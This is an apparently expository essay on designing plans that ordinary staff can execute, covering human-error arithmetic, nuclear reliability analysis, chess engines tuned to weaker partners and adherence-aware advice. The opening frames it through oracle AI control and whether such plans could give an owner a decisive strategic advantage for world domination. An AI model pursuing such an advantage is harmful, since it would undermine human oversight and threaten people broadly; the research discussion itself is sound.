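# Designing plans that ordinary organizations can execute reliably

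## What makes a plan executable, and why an advisor might give up quality for it

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) as a way to make a superintelligent machine less dangerous, since a machine that can only answer questions has fewer ways to steer the future toward flawed goals. They found that even an oracle is hard to control. If the control does work and the answers are honest and good, people still have to carry out the oracle's plans. A plan for running a hospital ward or building a fleet of ships depends on nurses or welders who have only the training they already have, and some of them may be off sick.

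The oracle here is an *advisor*, a person or system that designs a plan but does not carry it out. The nurses and welders are the *executors*. The *optimal plan* is the one that gives the best result if the executors perform every step perfectly, and a plan's *executability* is how likely the available executors are to carry it out correctly. The optimal plan can be less executable than a simpler one. An advisor that foresees more contingencies than any human planner has a reason to add a step for each of them, and the executors could get any added step wrong. So a good advisor might knowingly recommend a plan that is less than optimal because it is more executable.

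If the plan's owner has rivals, it matters a good deal how much quality the advisor gives up to make the plan executable. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The lead required depends on the competition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. Whether plans that ordinary staff can execute would ever give an owner such an advantage depends first on how much quality is lost by simplifying them and how much more reliably staff can then carry them out.

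### Short, easy and tolerant

People call a plan simple when it is short, easy to do, or hard to ruin. A plan can have any one of these properties without the others.

A longer plan can be easier for a novice to carry out. The consultancy ABS Group publishes a catalogue of the root causes of accidents, and its entry *Missing Steps/Content/Situation Not Covered* describes a mechanic whose instruction was to "replace the pump". The job took numerous separate actions, including an electrical lockout (cutting the power and securing it so that nobody can switch it back on during the work), and the mechanic got the lockout wrong. In a similar case from another entry, *Too Much/Too Little Detail*, an inexperienced mechanic made a mistake installing a piece of equipment because the procedure said only to take out the old item and put in a similar one. The catalogue recommends an outline with high-level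 steps for experienced users and detailed steps for inexperienced ones.

Even the number of steps in a plan depends on who is counting. In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a procedure for analysing human error in power plants. In its worked example, one line of an emergency procedure requires an operator to open five valves, which the operators regard as a single task. At the same plant, "verify" means to check a piece of equipment and correct it if it is in the wrong state, which a newcomer could not guess. An advisor trying to shorten a plan should therefore count the separate chances that the particular people carrying it out have to go wrong, rather than the lines of text.

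A plan or activity has *error tolerance* when a single mistake does little harm or somebody catches it. Ordinary speech has a lot of it. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for NRC staff, observe that people constantly make errors in reading, writing and talking, and that most have no consequences. A listener, for example, uses context to follow a stumbling sentence. Speakers also notice and correct many of their own mistakes. By contrast, packing a parachute and jumping is a two-step plan with no error tolerance.

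### The arithmetic of steps

Suppose a plan has $n$ steps and the executors get each one right independently with probability $p$. If any single failure ruins the plan, the plan succeeds with probability $p^n$.

If each step succeeds with probability $p = 0.98$, which sounds like competent work, an optimal plan of 60 steps succeeds about 30% of the time. If it is worth 100 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, its expected value is about 30. A simpler plan of 15 steps, worth only 60 if it succeeds, does so about 74% of the time, for an expected value of about 44. The advisor gives up 40% of the value of success, but the owner's expected value rises by nearly half.

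The same reasoning gives a rule for any single step. Adding a step multiplies the chance of success by $p$, so the step is worth adding only if it multiplies the value of the finished plan by more than $1/p$. With 2% errors, each step must raise that value by slightly more than 2%. These required gains compound over the long plan's 45 extra steps, so it would have to be worth about 149, rather than 100, to match the short plan's expected value.

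Political scientists know this calculation from *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984), a study of a federal development agency's efforts in Oakland. If a program needs many approvals and each is a little uncertain, multiplying the probabilities gives such a low chance of success that it seems paradoxical for any program to succeed. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested the model and concluded that the "proof" depended on its assumptions and that its probabilities had no empirical basis.

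Both complaints apply to the 60-step plan above. The 2% is invented, and the assumptions are about as harsh as assumptions can be.

### Checks, correlated errors and partial success

Checking can make a plan much more reliable without making its steps easier or fewer. A plan of 100 steps, each done correctly 99% of the time, succeeds only 37% of the time. If a check catches nine in ten errors before they do damage, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the plan succeeds 90% of the time.

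The same check would raise the 60-step plan's chance of success from 30% to 89%, for an expected value of about 89. The short plan with the check reaches only 58. When good checks take little effort, cutting steps loses more than it gains, so an advisor should look for places to add checks before looking for steps to cut. Catching nine errors in ten is plausible. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016) reports that a simplified version of the standard nuclear method assumes a probability of 0.1 that an error goes uncorrected.

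Adding more checks helps less than it seems to, because checkers tend to miss the same things. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) re-examined an earlier reactor safety study in which three operators each had a 10% chance of failing to act on an alarm in time. The earlier study multiplied the three figures to get a one in 1,000 chance that all three would fail. Swain and Guttmann raised this to about one in 100, because people in the same control room, including a supervisor and a novice, do not fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues similarly find that the combined effect of several methods for finding software faults depends on the overlap between them as well as on how good each one is. If some faults are hard for everyone to see, a second checker adds less than multiplying the failure rates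 would suggest.

Correlation between errors at different steps has the opposite effect. Suppose the average error rate stays at 2%, but half of the crews make no mistakes and the other half err at 4% of steps. The 60-step plan now succeeds about 54% of the time, up from 30%, because more of the mistakes fall on crews that have already ruined the plan. The long plan's expected value is now 54, higher than the short plan's 46. An advisor that could tell the crews apart could raise the expected value to about 66 by giving the long plan to the careful crews and the short plan to the rest. So besides the average error rate, an advisor needs to know whether mistakes are spread evenly or concentrated in particular people, sites or shifts.

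Many plans also don't fit the assumption that one failure ruins everything. If each of the 60 steps contributes its share of the value independently, 98% accuracy per step delivers an average of 98 out of 100, while the short plan delivers about 59, so simplifying only loses value. Other plans can tolerate a few failures. At the same accuracy, a 60-step plan that survives any one failed step succeeds 66% of the time, and one that survives any two succeeds 88% of the time. The case for giving up quality is therefore strongest when late steps depend on early ones and nobody discovers a mistake until the end.

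### How often people make mistakes

Engineers have tried to estimate $p$ for decades, in a field called human reliability analysis. The most widely used method comes from the handbook Swain and Guttmann finished for the NRC in 1983. Boring and Gertman quote its error rate for routine, repetitive tasks as between 3 in 1,000 operations and 1 in 100. The NRC's companion procedure gives a lower rate for most nuclear-plant tasks, on the order of 1 in 1,000. *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* (2018) uses values from NASA, European air traffic control and the NRC, and gives a usual range of 0.1% to 10%, with most safety-critical work in the lower part. For a task closer to office work, *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) gives a typical spelling error rate of 0.5% to 2.4% of words.

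Here is what those rates do to the two plans, with the harsh assumptions back in force:

| Errors per step | Expected value, 60 steps worth 100 | Expected value, 15 steps worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 84 | 57 |
| 1% | 55 | 52 |
| 2% | 30 | 44 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 12 |

The long and short plans perform equally well at an error rate of about 1.1%, which is just above the range for routine work by trained people and in the middle of the range for spelling. Well-trained staff doing familiar work should probably use the long plan. The case for the short plan depends on staff being new to the work, rushed, or guessing at what the instructions mean. This is true of many ordinary organizations, but it has to be true of the one being advised.

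These rates are all estimates. The handbook's figures draw on data from reactor control rooms, weapons manufacturing and chemical processing, with expert opinion filling the gaps. Swain and Guttmann say they based one of their worked analyses on judgment because no hard data existed, and that only the order of magnitude mattered. NRC staff have since collected far more evidence from simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments, but expert judgment is still one of the sources.

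Applying an error rate from one kind of work to another is also risky. Boring and Gertman give the example of a concert pianist playing the first movement of Mozart's concerto K. 453, which takes 3,996 critical keystrokes. The rates for routine tasks predict between 12 and 40 wrong notes per performance, enough to end a pianist's career. But a pianist has rehearsed that sequence far more than any valve operator has rehearsed a task. In emergencies, people make more errors than the routine rates predict. For most actions half an hour after a large break in a reactor's cooling pipes, the handbook assumes an error rate of 10%. An admittedly speculative curve has operators acting correctly only one time in four at eight minutes.

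### What an advisor can change

A case study by Swain and Guttmann shows what is involved in redesigning a plan for the people who carry it out. After a large pipe break at one reactor, the operators had about eight minutes to switch the emergency cooling over to water that had collected in the sump. The shift supervisor, whom the analysts considered the best operator at the plant, walked through the written procedure from a "go" signal and barely finished in time, with no allowance for hesitation or a faulty instrument.

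The analysts did not change the physics of the plan. They recommended that operators complete the switch before taking any of the steps meant mainly to save money. They also proposed reordering the remaining steps so that operators would walk less between panels, and relabeling the controls. The plant had already taken one decision away from operators by telling them to assume that a pipe had broken, and to start, when certain alarms appeared. Swain and Guttmann expected substantial gains from their proposals but declined to estimate them before the plant had made the changes.

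They did estimate figures for another plant, where operators had to start a backup water supply by hand. With dozens of alarms sounding, they put the chance that an operator would fail to start it within five minutes at 25%. The plant had a blanket rule to switch to the backup whenever the reactor shut down from above 15% power, which lowered their estimate to 5%. Giving the job to a second operator with no other duties lowered it to 0.2%. All three numbers are judgments. But the rule will presumably start the backup on some occasions when an expert would have seen no need, and the plant has to pay the second operator to wait in a small marked area of the control room.

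These changes affect different parts of the calculation. Dropping or postponing steps reduces $n$. Prescribing the steps in advance raises $p$ by sparing people decisions they would make badly under pressure. Clearer labels and better-designed parts also raise $p$, and the most extreme form of this is a mistake-proofing device, which makes the wrong action physically impossible. Built-in checks don't change $n$ or $p$, but they reduce the number of errors that matter.

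An advisor can also delegate the method by stating the result it wants and letting the staff decide how to reach it. They will probably choose a worse method than the advisor would have, but it will be one they know, and they can try something else when a step fails. Delegation is nearly the opposite of prescription, and the multiplication doesn't show which raises $p$ more. That depends on how much the staff already know and whether they face the situation the advisor planned for.

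## Chess engines that choose moves a weaker partner can follow

Chess is convenient for measuring what an advisor gains by giving up some of a plan's quality to make it easier to execute. Programs have outplayed every human since about 2005, other programs imitate people of almost any strength, and the result of a game shows clearly whether a plan worked. Several groups have used chess to test whether a superhuman program should choose suboptimal moves when a weaker partner has to continue the game. It usually should, but how much move quality it should give up depends on how weak the partner is and how soon the program gets another turn.

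### Why the best move can be bad advice

A chess engine rates each move on the assumption that both sides will play almost perfectly afterwards. If a winning attack needs six exact moves in a row, the engine counts the game as won. A club player who follows the engine's advice but misses the third move may lose a game that a simpler move would have drawn.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, described the problem with the same multiplication that governs a plan of many steps. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in engine evaluation between the best move and the second best, and let $\Delta_0$ be the gap at which a player starts to tell them apart. The player picks the better of the two with probability

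$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

and the chance of finding a whole sequence of best moves is the product of these probabilities. Barthelemy set $\Delta_0$ at the value of one pawn for beginners and a tenth of a pawn for experts, and applied the formula to positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. A beginner in this model typically has about a 1% chance of finding the best moves for both sides over the next four turns.

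That figure exaggerates the danger. When two moves are nearly equal, the model player is guessing, but a wrong guess barely worsens the position. Weak players get into serious trouble when the second-best move loses and they can't see why. The formula treats large gaps as easy to see, so it leaves out most of those positions. To find them, researchers need a record of the moves weak players make.

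McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used such a record to build Maia, a family of engines that predict human moves. They trained nine versions on games from the website Lichess, each on players within one narrow band of ratings between 1100 and 1900. (A rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and the Lichess average is about 1525.) Handicapping the ordinary engine Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it could search was a poor substitute, because the handicapped versions made different mistakes from the ones people make. Stronger versions of Stockfish predicted even weak players' moves better than weaker versions did.

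### Two games for a strong and a weak partner

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired Maia with much stronger engines to study *skill compatibility*. They count a strong player as skill-compatible if a much weaker one can take over at any moment and still do well. Their weak partner was the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess. The standard strong partner was a version of Leela with a superhuman rating of about 3050. Leela is an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero.

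They used two games. In the tag-team game, each side has one strong and one weak partner, who can't consult each other, and a coin toss before every move decides which partner plays it. In hand-and-brain, which people also play for fun, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner (the hand) chooses the move. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he chose inferior moves because they suited a weaker hand. Tag team resembles a job that passes back and forth between an expert and a novice, while hand-and-brain resembles advice that narrows the options and leaves the final decision to someone else.

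Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of strong partner to replace Leela:

- The *tree agent* searches ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations, so it explores the games that 1100-rated players would probably produce. It contains no superhuman engine.
- The *expector agent* calculates averages. In tag team it takes five promising moves, simulates the four possible results of the next two coin tosses using models of the other three players, and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. In hand-and-brain it names the piece type for which the hand's likely moves are best on average.
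- The *attuned agent* is Leela after extra training on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

Each agent then played with a Maia partner against a team of Leela and an identical Maia. A draw counted as half a win, so a score of 50% would mean the agent was no better a partner than Leela.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand-and-brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
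| Expector agent | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

(The solo scores for the expector and attuned agents belong to their tag-team versions.)

All three agents are better partners than Leela, though they are much weaker players. The tree agent scores under 1% against Leela in ordinary chess. Weakness alone doesn't explain why they are better partners, since Maia loses heavily in both games when it takes the strong partner's role.

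A score of 66.5% corresponds to a rating lead of about 120 points under the usual rating formula. That is a clear advantage, but the opponent still takes about a third of the points.

The expector gave up little to gain this advantage. Hamade and colleagues used Leela to estimate how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In tag team, the expector's moves reduced it by 1.37 percentage points on average and the opposing Leela's by 1.16, a difference of about 0.2 points per move. The expector's weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner.

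### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

The expector could have created that gap between the two weak players by leaving its own partner positions that were easy to play, or by leaving the opposing weak player positions that were easy to get wrong. Only the first is relevant to how easily a plan can be executed.

To separate the effect of tricking opponents from that of helping the partner, Hamade and colleagues made two cut-down expectors. The tricking version looked ahead only to the opponents' next move, so it could not plan for its own partner. The helping version looked further but assumed that Leela would always make the opponents' reply, so it could not plan to provoke mistakes. The tricking version scored 62.5% and the helping version 57.0%, compared with 66.5% for the full expector. The team suspects that tricking is easier because the opponent being tricked may move next,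 whereas an opponent always moves before the partner can use any help.

The tree agent scored 60% in hand-and-brain mostly by tricking its opponents into worse moves. Its hand played slightly worse moves under its guidance than it would have played alone. But after the tree agent steered its hand to a different piece and got the move it wanted, the opponents' next move lost 4.8 points, compared with 3.8 after Leela did the same. The expector was the only brain that improved its own hand's moves, and it scored 56.5%. The best estimate of the score from helping alone is therefore close to 57% in both games.

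An organization's rivals also rely on fallible staff, so tricking them could matter to an advisor's owner. There is also better evidence that tricking works on people. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) studied odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. An engine playing without its queen and using standard search won 35% of games against a fixed opponent when it examined 800 positions per move, but 25% when it examined 20,000. The extra searching made it play more like a top-level player who expects good replies. Joshi's method stops improving the opponent's imagined replies after a short search but keeps improving the engine's own moves. This raised the win rate at 20,000 positions to 82% and added about 150 rating points to the engine's online results against humans.

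### How well the advisor must know its partner

All of these agents had a model of the player who would take over. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the 1100-rated Maia with the 1900-rated one, the expector designed for the weaker partner fell from 66.5% to 53% in tag team. In hand-and-brain, the attuned agent fell to 37.5%, so unmodified Leela was the better partner. Overestimating the partner was less harmful, since every agent designed for a 1900-rated partner still beat Leela when it played with the 1100-rated one, though sometimes barely. Hamade and colleagues think that the agents designed for weak players take bigger risks, such as setting traps that a 1900-rated opponent doesn't fall for. An advisor that is unsure of its executors' skill should probably assume they are more skilled rather than less.

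The expector does better when it is designed for its partner's particular mistakes as well as their skill level. The group also tested it with models of 23 individual Lichess players, giving it only the generic Maia nearest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it won by a statistically clear margin with 18 of the 23. For two other players, the group built an expector around the player's own model, and the scores rose from 57% to 68% and from 53% to 66.5%. When the weak partner was a version of Stockfish handicapped to Maia's strength but prone to different mistakes, the expector designed for Maia scored 44%.

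Being better at chess doesn't make up for not knowing the partner. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) had two programs of similar strength propose moves, and a third program, the manager, chose between them when they differed. The better of the two programs scored 0.40 alone against a fixed opponent. With a strong engine as manager, the team scored 0.48. Having the engine search much deeper raised this only to about 0.50, although at that depth it would have scored 0.94 playing alone. A manager that learned only from the team's results, without being taught the rules, reached 0.54, and one that could simulate both partners and the opponent reached 0.80.

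Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that a manager can be so smart that it fails to allow for what weaker players will do after the current move. However, the trained manager lost its lead when one of the two partners was clearly stronger than the other, and the expert engine chose better.

### Valuing a move by what a person will do next

Hamade and colleagues did not test humans. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues did in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), and they also worked out the best advice for when the advisor can step in only once.

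Their derivation compares two ways of valuing a position. Call a rule that says which action to take in each situation a *policy*. The ordinary value function, $V^{\pi^*}(s)$, is the expected result from position $s$ if the optimal policy $\pi^*$ chooses every later move. The *human value function*, $V^{\pi_H}(s)$, is the expected result if a human of a given rating, with policy $\pi_H$, plays the rest of the game. Similarly, $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ and $Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)$ are the values of making move $a$ now and continuing in each of those ways. An engine recommends the move with the highest $Q^{\pi^*}$. But if the advisor gets only one intervention, the human makes every later move, and the best recommendation is

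$$a = \arg\max_{a} Q^{\pi_H}(s,a).$$

The gain from stepping in, compared with leaving the human alone, is $Q^{\pi_H}(s,a) - V^{\pi_H}(s)$, and the best position to step in is the one where that gain is largest.

Suppose one move wins if the player then finds five exact replies, and loses otherwise. An engine values it at 1. If the player finds each reply with probability 0.8, the move's human value is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. Another move leads to a comfortable endgame that the engine values at 0.7 and from which this player scores 0.6 on average. The engine recommends the first move, although the player's average score is nearly twice as high with the second.

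Narayanan and colleagues estimated the human value function by training a network on 256 million positions from Lichess games to predict the next move and the final result for players rated from 400 to 2800. They took 100,000 random positions at each of five ratings and simulated how games would continue after different moves. For 800-rated players, the move with the highest human value won more often than Stockfish's move, by over 2 percentage points. For 2400-rated players, the difference was about 0.3 points. These modest gains may be overstated, because the same network recommended the moves and played out the games.

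The experiment with people avoids that circularity. Twenty players from local chess clubs played 600 games, each starting just after one of three moves: one from the human baseline, Stockfish's choice, or the move with the highest human value. The participants didn't have to understand or accept a recommendation, because the researchers had already played the move. In the lowest rating group, players won over 35 percentage points more often after the human-value move than after Stockfish's. The advantage was statistically significant for players rated below 2000. In the highest rating group, there was no difference.

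The 35-point gap was measured on positions where the researchers' model predicted a gap of at least 20 points, so it is not an average benefit across all positions. They chose positions this way because, with gaps as small as those in the simulation, a test on random positions could have required tens of thousands of games. This selection also favours positions where the model happens to be wrong, which may be why the predicted gap vanished for the strongest players. The result for the weakest players is more impressive given this bias, because their gap was larger than predicted. Stockfish's move is probably good enough for most people most of the time, but occasionally disastrous for a novice.

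The design also fixes the adherence level at 100%, meaning that executors always follow the advice instead of doing what they usually do. Real players could reject a strange-looking move.

### How often the advisor can step in

Narayanan and colleagues also simulated games in which an advisor could repeatedly step in and choose a player's move. For 800-rated players, moves chosen by human value did better than Stockfish's as long as the advisor made no more than about half of the player's moves. For 2400-rated players, the limit was about one move in 20. Above those limits, Stockfish's moves did better.

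The reason is that the formula assumes the human will finish the game alone. If an engine will make many of the later moves, that assumption is too pessimistic and the advice too cautious. The correct calculation would value each move by how the human and the advisor will play together afterward, but this is hard to compute because it depends on when the advisor will step in again.

The tag-team expector does a short version of that calculation. It makes half of its team's moves, allows for the coin toss, and still beats Leela. So an advisor that can return often should plan for the mixture of expert and novice decisions that will follow, rather than simply switch to optimal moves. It can also use harder plans than an advisor that hands over a document and leaves.

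Timing can matter more than the choice of move. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) studied cheating by giving an engine set to a rating of 1500 a few moves from Stockfish at full strength. Without help, the weaker engine scored 0.515 against an equal opponent. One move of help at a random moment made no difference, and five random ones raised the score only to 0.585. A single move given when its expected gain was at least as large as the gain from waiting raised the score to 0.705, and two well-timed moves raised it to 0.822.

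Keren's helper always supplied its own preferred move, even when the resulting position would be hard to play. It adapted only the timing of its help to the weak player, and it found one or two decisions that were worth more than all the others. All the players were engines, so the exact gains may not carry over to people. But an advisor whose staff can handle only one or two changes would do well to look for decisions like these and leave the rest as it is.

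### From the chessboard to other work

Researchers have tested a close relative of hand-and-brain outside chess, on many more people. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 participants fight simulated forest fires by choosing which burning square to put out next. An AI system blocked every option except those it scored close to the best, and the participant chose among the rest. With the best setting for how much to block, participants did about 30% better than people playing unaided and about 2% better than the AI alone. In this game, leaving people some choice did not worsen results and may have improved them. However, the AI was an ordinary trained network with room for improvement, and people might improve less on a truly superhuman one. The human hand-and-brain experiment by Nargund, Caetano and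 colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, can't show whether they would, because the AI partner was a Maia rated only 1500.

Software work provides a version of the interruption test. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had expensive language models start long programming tasks and a small, cheap one finish them. Kimi K3 solved 73.5% of one set of tasks alone. When it handed over to the small model 45% of the way through its usual run, the two solved 72.6% at well under half the cost. Good handovers tended to come once a working draft existed, tests had produced some feedback, and the remaining problem was narrow. In one case the program was still broken, but the stronger model had traced the fault to a small part of it, and the weaker model finished the job. Expensive models were often bad at judging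 when to hand over. Kimi K3 was told to do so when the work was ready, but it never did in 113 tasks.

A planner can also be trained directly for its executor. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, rewarded a language model partly for how much its written reasoning raised a second, fixed model's success rate. On programming tasks, this training beat training with a reward for correct final results alone by 2 to 2.6 percentage points. However, the planner and executor came from the same model family, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where their abilities differ widely.

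Chess suits this kind of advisor unusually well because the rules never change and Lichess holds billions of games that record the mistakes of players of known skill. A hospital or shipyard has nothing comparable, so an advisor there would have to predict people's errors from much less evidence. The results with mismatched partners suggest that an advisor that predicts errors poorly can do worse than one that simply recommends the optimal plan.

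In other ways the game makes the advisor's task harder. Leela and its partners could not explain a move, ask whether the weak player understood it, or practise the follow-up together. A human coach can do all three, and a minute's conversation might make playable some optimal moves that look impossible to follow. On the other hand, chess players almost always manage to make the move they have chosen. The weak partners in these experiments chose badly, but they did not make execution errors such as dropping a part, misreading a label or forgetting a step halfway through.

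## Advice that people follow only part of the time

People at work often reject advice, which nobody in the chess experiments could do. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022; published in *Management Science* in 2026) explains how an advisor should change its advice when it expects people to ignore some of it. The paper cites a field experiment in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which cut profitability by nearly 6%. It also cites a World Health Organization estimate that adherence to long-term treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%.

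### Mixing advice with habit

In their model, people follow the advice with probability $\theta$, the adherence level, and otherwise do what they usually do. If $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the recommended policy and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is habit, the policy in effect is

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}.$$

Most advice-giving software computes the recommended policy, $\pi_{\text{alg}}$, that would perform best if people always followed it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead choose $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ to optimize $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, the policy that results when people follow the advice only part of the time.

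Their simplest example has five states, one of which they suggest thinking of as a newly introduced treatment. On that reading, a doctor first chooses between a familiar treatment and a new one, then chooses a follow-up. The right follow-up leads to a lasting recovery worth 1 per period, and the wrong one leads to nothing. The new treatment also brings an immediate benefit of 0.1. The discount factor is 0.5, so a benefit loses half its value with each period of delay.

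The doctor habitually gives the familiar treatment with the right follow-up, which returns 0.50. The advice is to give the new treatment with the right follow-up, which returns 0.55 if the doctor always complies. But the doctor isn't used to the new treatment and would follow it up wrongly out of habit. The advice also includes the wrong follow-up for the familiar treatment. This does no harm if the doctor always complies, because the doctor then never gives the familiar treatment.

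If the doctor follows each piece of advice with probability $\theta$, the return is

$$R(\theta) = 0.50 + \theta(\theta - 0.95).$$

At 90% adherence this comes to 0.455, which is worse than no advice. In 9% of cases the doctor starts the new treatment as advised but follows up from habit, and in another 9% the doctor starts the familiar treatment from habit but follows up as advised. In both cases a recovery worth 0.50 is lost, which lowers the average by 0.09, while the new treatment's extra benefit raises it by only 0.045.

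| Adherence level | Habit alone | Original advice | Corrected advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.455 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.524 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The corrected advice differs only in a line telling doctors who have given the familiar treatment to follow it up as usual. That line halves the loss from mixing and lowers the adherence level at which the advice beats habit from 95% to 90%. An advisor that expected full compliance would have no reason to include it, but real staff sometimes depart from a plan, so the plan needs to tell them what to do after they have.

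Training doctors in the right follow-up to the new treatment before anyone recommended it would help more. The corrected advice would then return 0.545 at 90% adherence, and it would beat the old practice at any adherence above zero.

The harm comes from following advice for part of a case and habit for the rest. If nine doctors in ten always complied and the tenth never did, adherence would still be 90%, but even the original advice would return 0.545 on average. In the model, however, people decide each time whether to comply. Where people behave this way, an advisor might do better to ask staff to adopt all of a plan or none of it.

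### What to recommend at each adherence level

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 100%, there are problems where partly following the optimal plan does worse than habit by an arbitrarily large margin. Giving the future more weight in the treatment example is enough to show this. With a discount factor of 0.99, habit returns about 98.0 and following the advice fully adds only 0.1, but following it 90% of the time returns about 80.5.

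An advisor that allows for adherence never does worse than habit, because it can always recommend what people already do. It also isn't hard to compute the best advice if the advisor knows $\theta$ and knows what people usually do. Let $q(s,a)$ be the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. If habit always picks the same action in a given situation, the value of being in that situation is

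$$v(s) = \theta \max_a q(s,a) + (1-\theta)\,q(s,\pi_{\text{base}}(s)),$$

and the advisor recommends the action that achieves the maximum. Habit becomes part of the environment, and standard methods solve the rest.

As adherence changes, the best advice stays the same over a range and then changes abruptly. In the treatment example with a discount factor of 0.5, the best advice is the corrected plan when adherence is above 90% and plain habit when it is below. In every problem, the advisor can ignore adherence and recommend the optimal plan once adherence exceeds some level short of 100%.

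If the advisor knows only that adherence lies within some range, designing the plan for the bottom of that range gives the best worst case. Here, guessing too low only pushes the advice toward familiar practice, whereas in chess it was safer to guess high.

When each decision stands alone, as with a stream of unrelated patients who each need one treatment, the best advice doesn't depend on how often people follow it, provided they are equally likely to follow any advice. Ignored advice is wasted, but it doesn't leave anyone in an unfamiliar situation. However, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet think people may more readily accept advice that is close to what they already do. Suppose one change to a procedure is worth 10 but staff would adopt it only 30% of the time, while a milder change is worth 5 and they would adopt it 80% of the time. The first is worth 3 on average and the second is worth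 4, so the advisor should recommend the milder change even for a single decision, although it gives up half of the theoretical gain.

The quality of people's habits also matters a great deal. In a standard machine-maintenance problem, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet found that ignoring partial adherence lost up to 13% of the achievable return when staff habitually never repaired anything, but at most 4% when their habit was more sensible. They also simulated a drug for which the best policy is a low dose for healthier patients and a high dose for sicker ones. If doctors habitually gave everyone the low dose, the optimal plan was the best advice only when adherence was at least 82%, whereas 20% was enough if they habitually gave everyone the high dose. An advisor therefore needs to find out both how often staff ignore advice and what they do instead.

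### Advising only at critical moments

People may also follow advice less readily if they get too much of it. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the model so that adherence can vary with both the situation and the advice. The advisor can also stay silent, and it incurs a fixed penalty, $\beta$, for each piece of advice, since constant advice can annoy someone who is driving or playing a game.

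With this penalty, the advisor speaks only when doing so, and advising optimally from then on, gains at least $\beta$ over leaving the person alone for the rest of the task. It has little reason to advise an expert who is already doing nearly as well as possible, or someone who is doing badly but hardly ever listens. Raising $\beta$ step by step shows which moments matter most, because the advisor still speaks at those moments after it has stopped speaking at others. Well-timed help was also worth far more than random help in chess, but there the weaker player always took it.

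Chen and colleagues also designed an algorithm that learns adherence from experience. It starts by assuming that people always comply, then lowers its estimate as they refuse advice. It starts high because an advisor that cautiously recommends existing practice would never learn whether people would accept anything else. As Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out, when advice matches habit, nobody can tell whether a person followed the advice. But in the treatment example, the optimistic advisor would begin by recommending the new treatment, and patients would bear any harm that resulted while it learned how often its advice was followed.

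The education could be long. Suppose the advisor already knows how the task works and what people usually do, and has only adherence left to learn. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of attempts on which its advice falls short of the best by more than $\epsilon$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H^2S^2A}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the task, $S$ the number of situations and $A$ the number of possible actions. For ten steps, ten situations and three actions, with $\epsilon$ equal to the largest reward available in one step, this is about 30,000 attempts, leaving aside constants and logarithms. It is a worst-case guarantee, and learning may be much faster in practice. Still, a hospital or shipyard would need a long time to repeat any plan so often. A large warehouse packs that many boxes in a day.

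### Larger boxes at Alibaba

The best field evidence for adjusting advice to the people who receive it comes from such warehouses. The Chinese retailer Alibaba uses an algorithm to choose a box for each order and the sequence in which workers should pack the items. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (Imdahl, 2023) reports that when workers switched boxes, they chose a larger one about three-quarters of the time, and that switching increased packing time by about half.

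The original algorithm was designed to minimize wasted space in the box. A tight fit is optimal if the packer can achieve it, but an order with many items or odd shapes can be hard to pack as prescribed. A worker who gives up and fetches a larger box has presumably lost the time spent on the first attempt.

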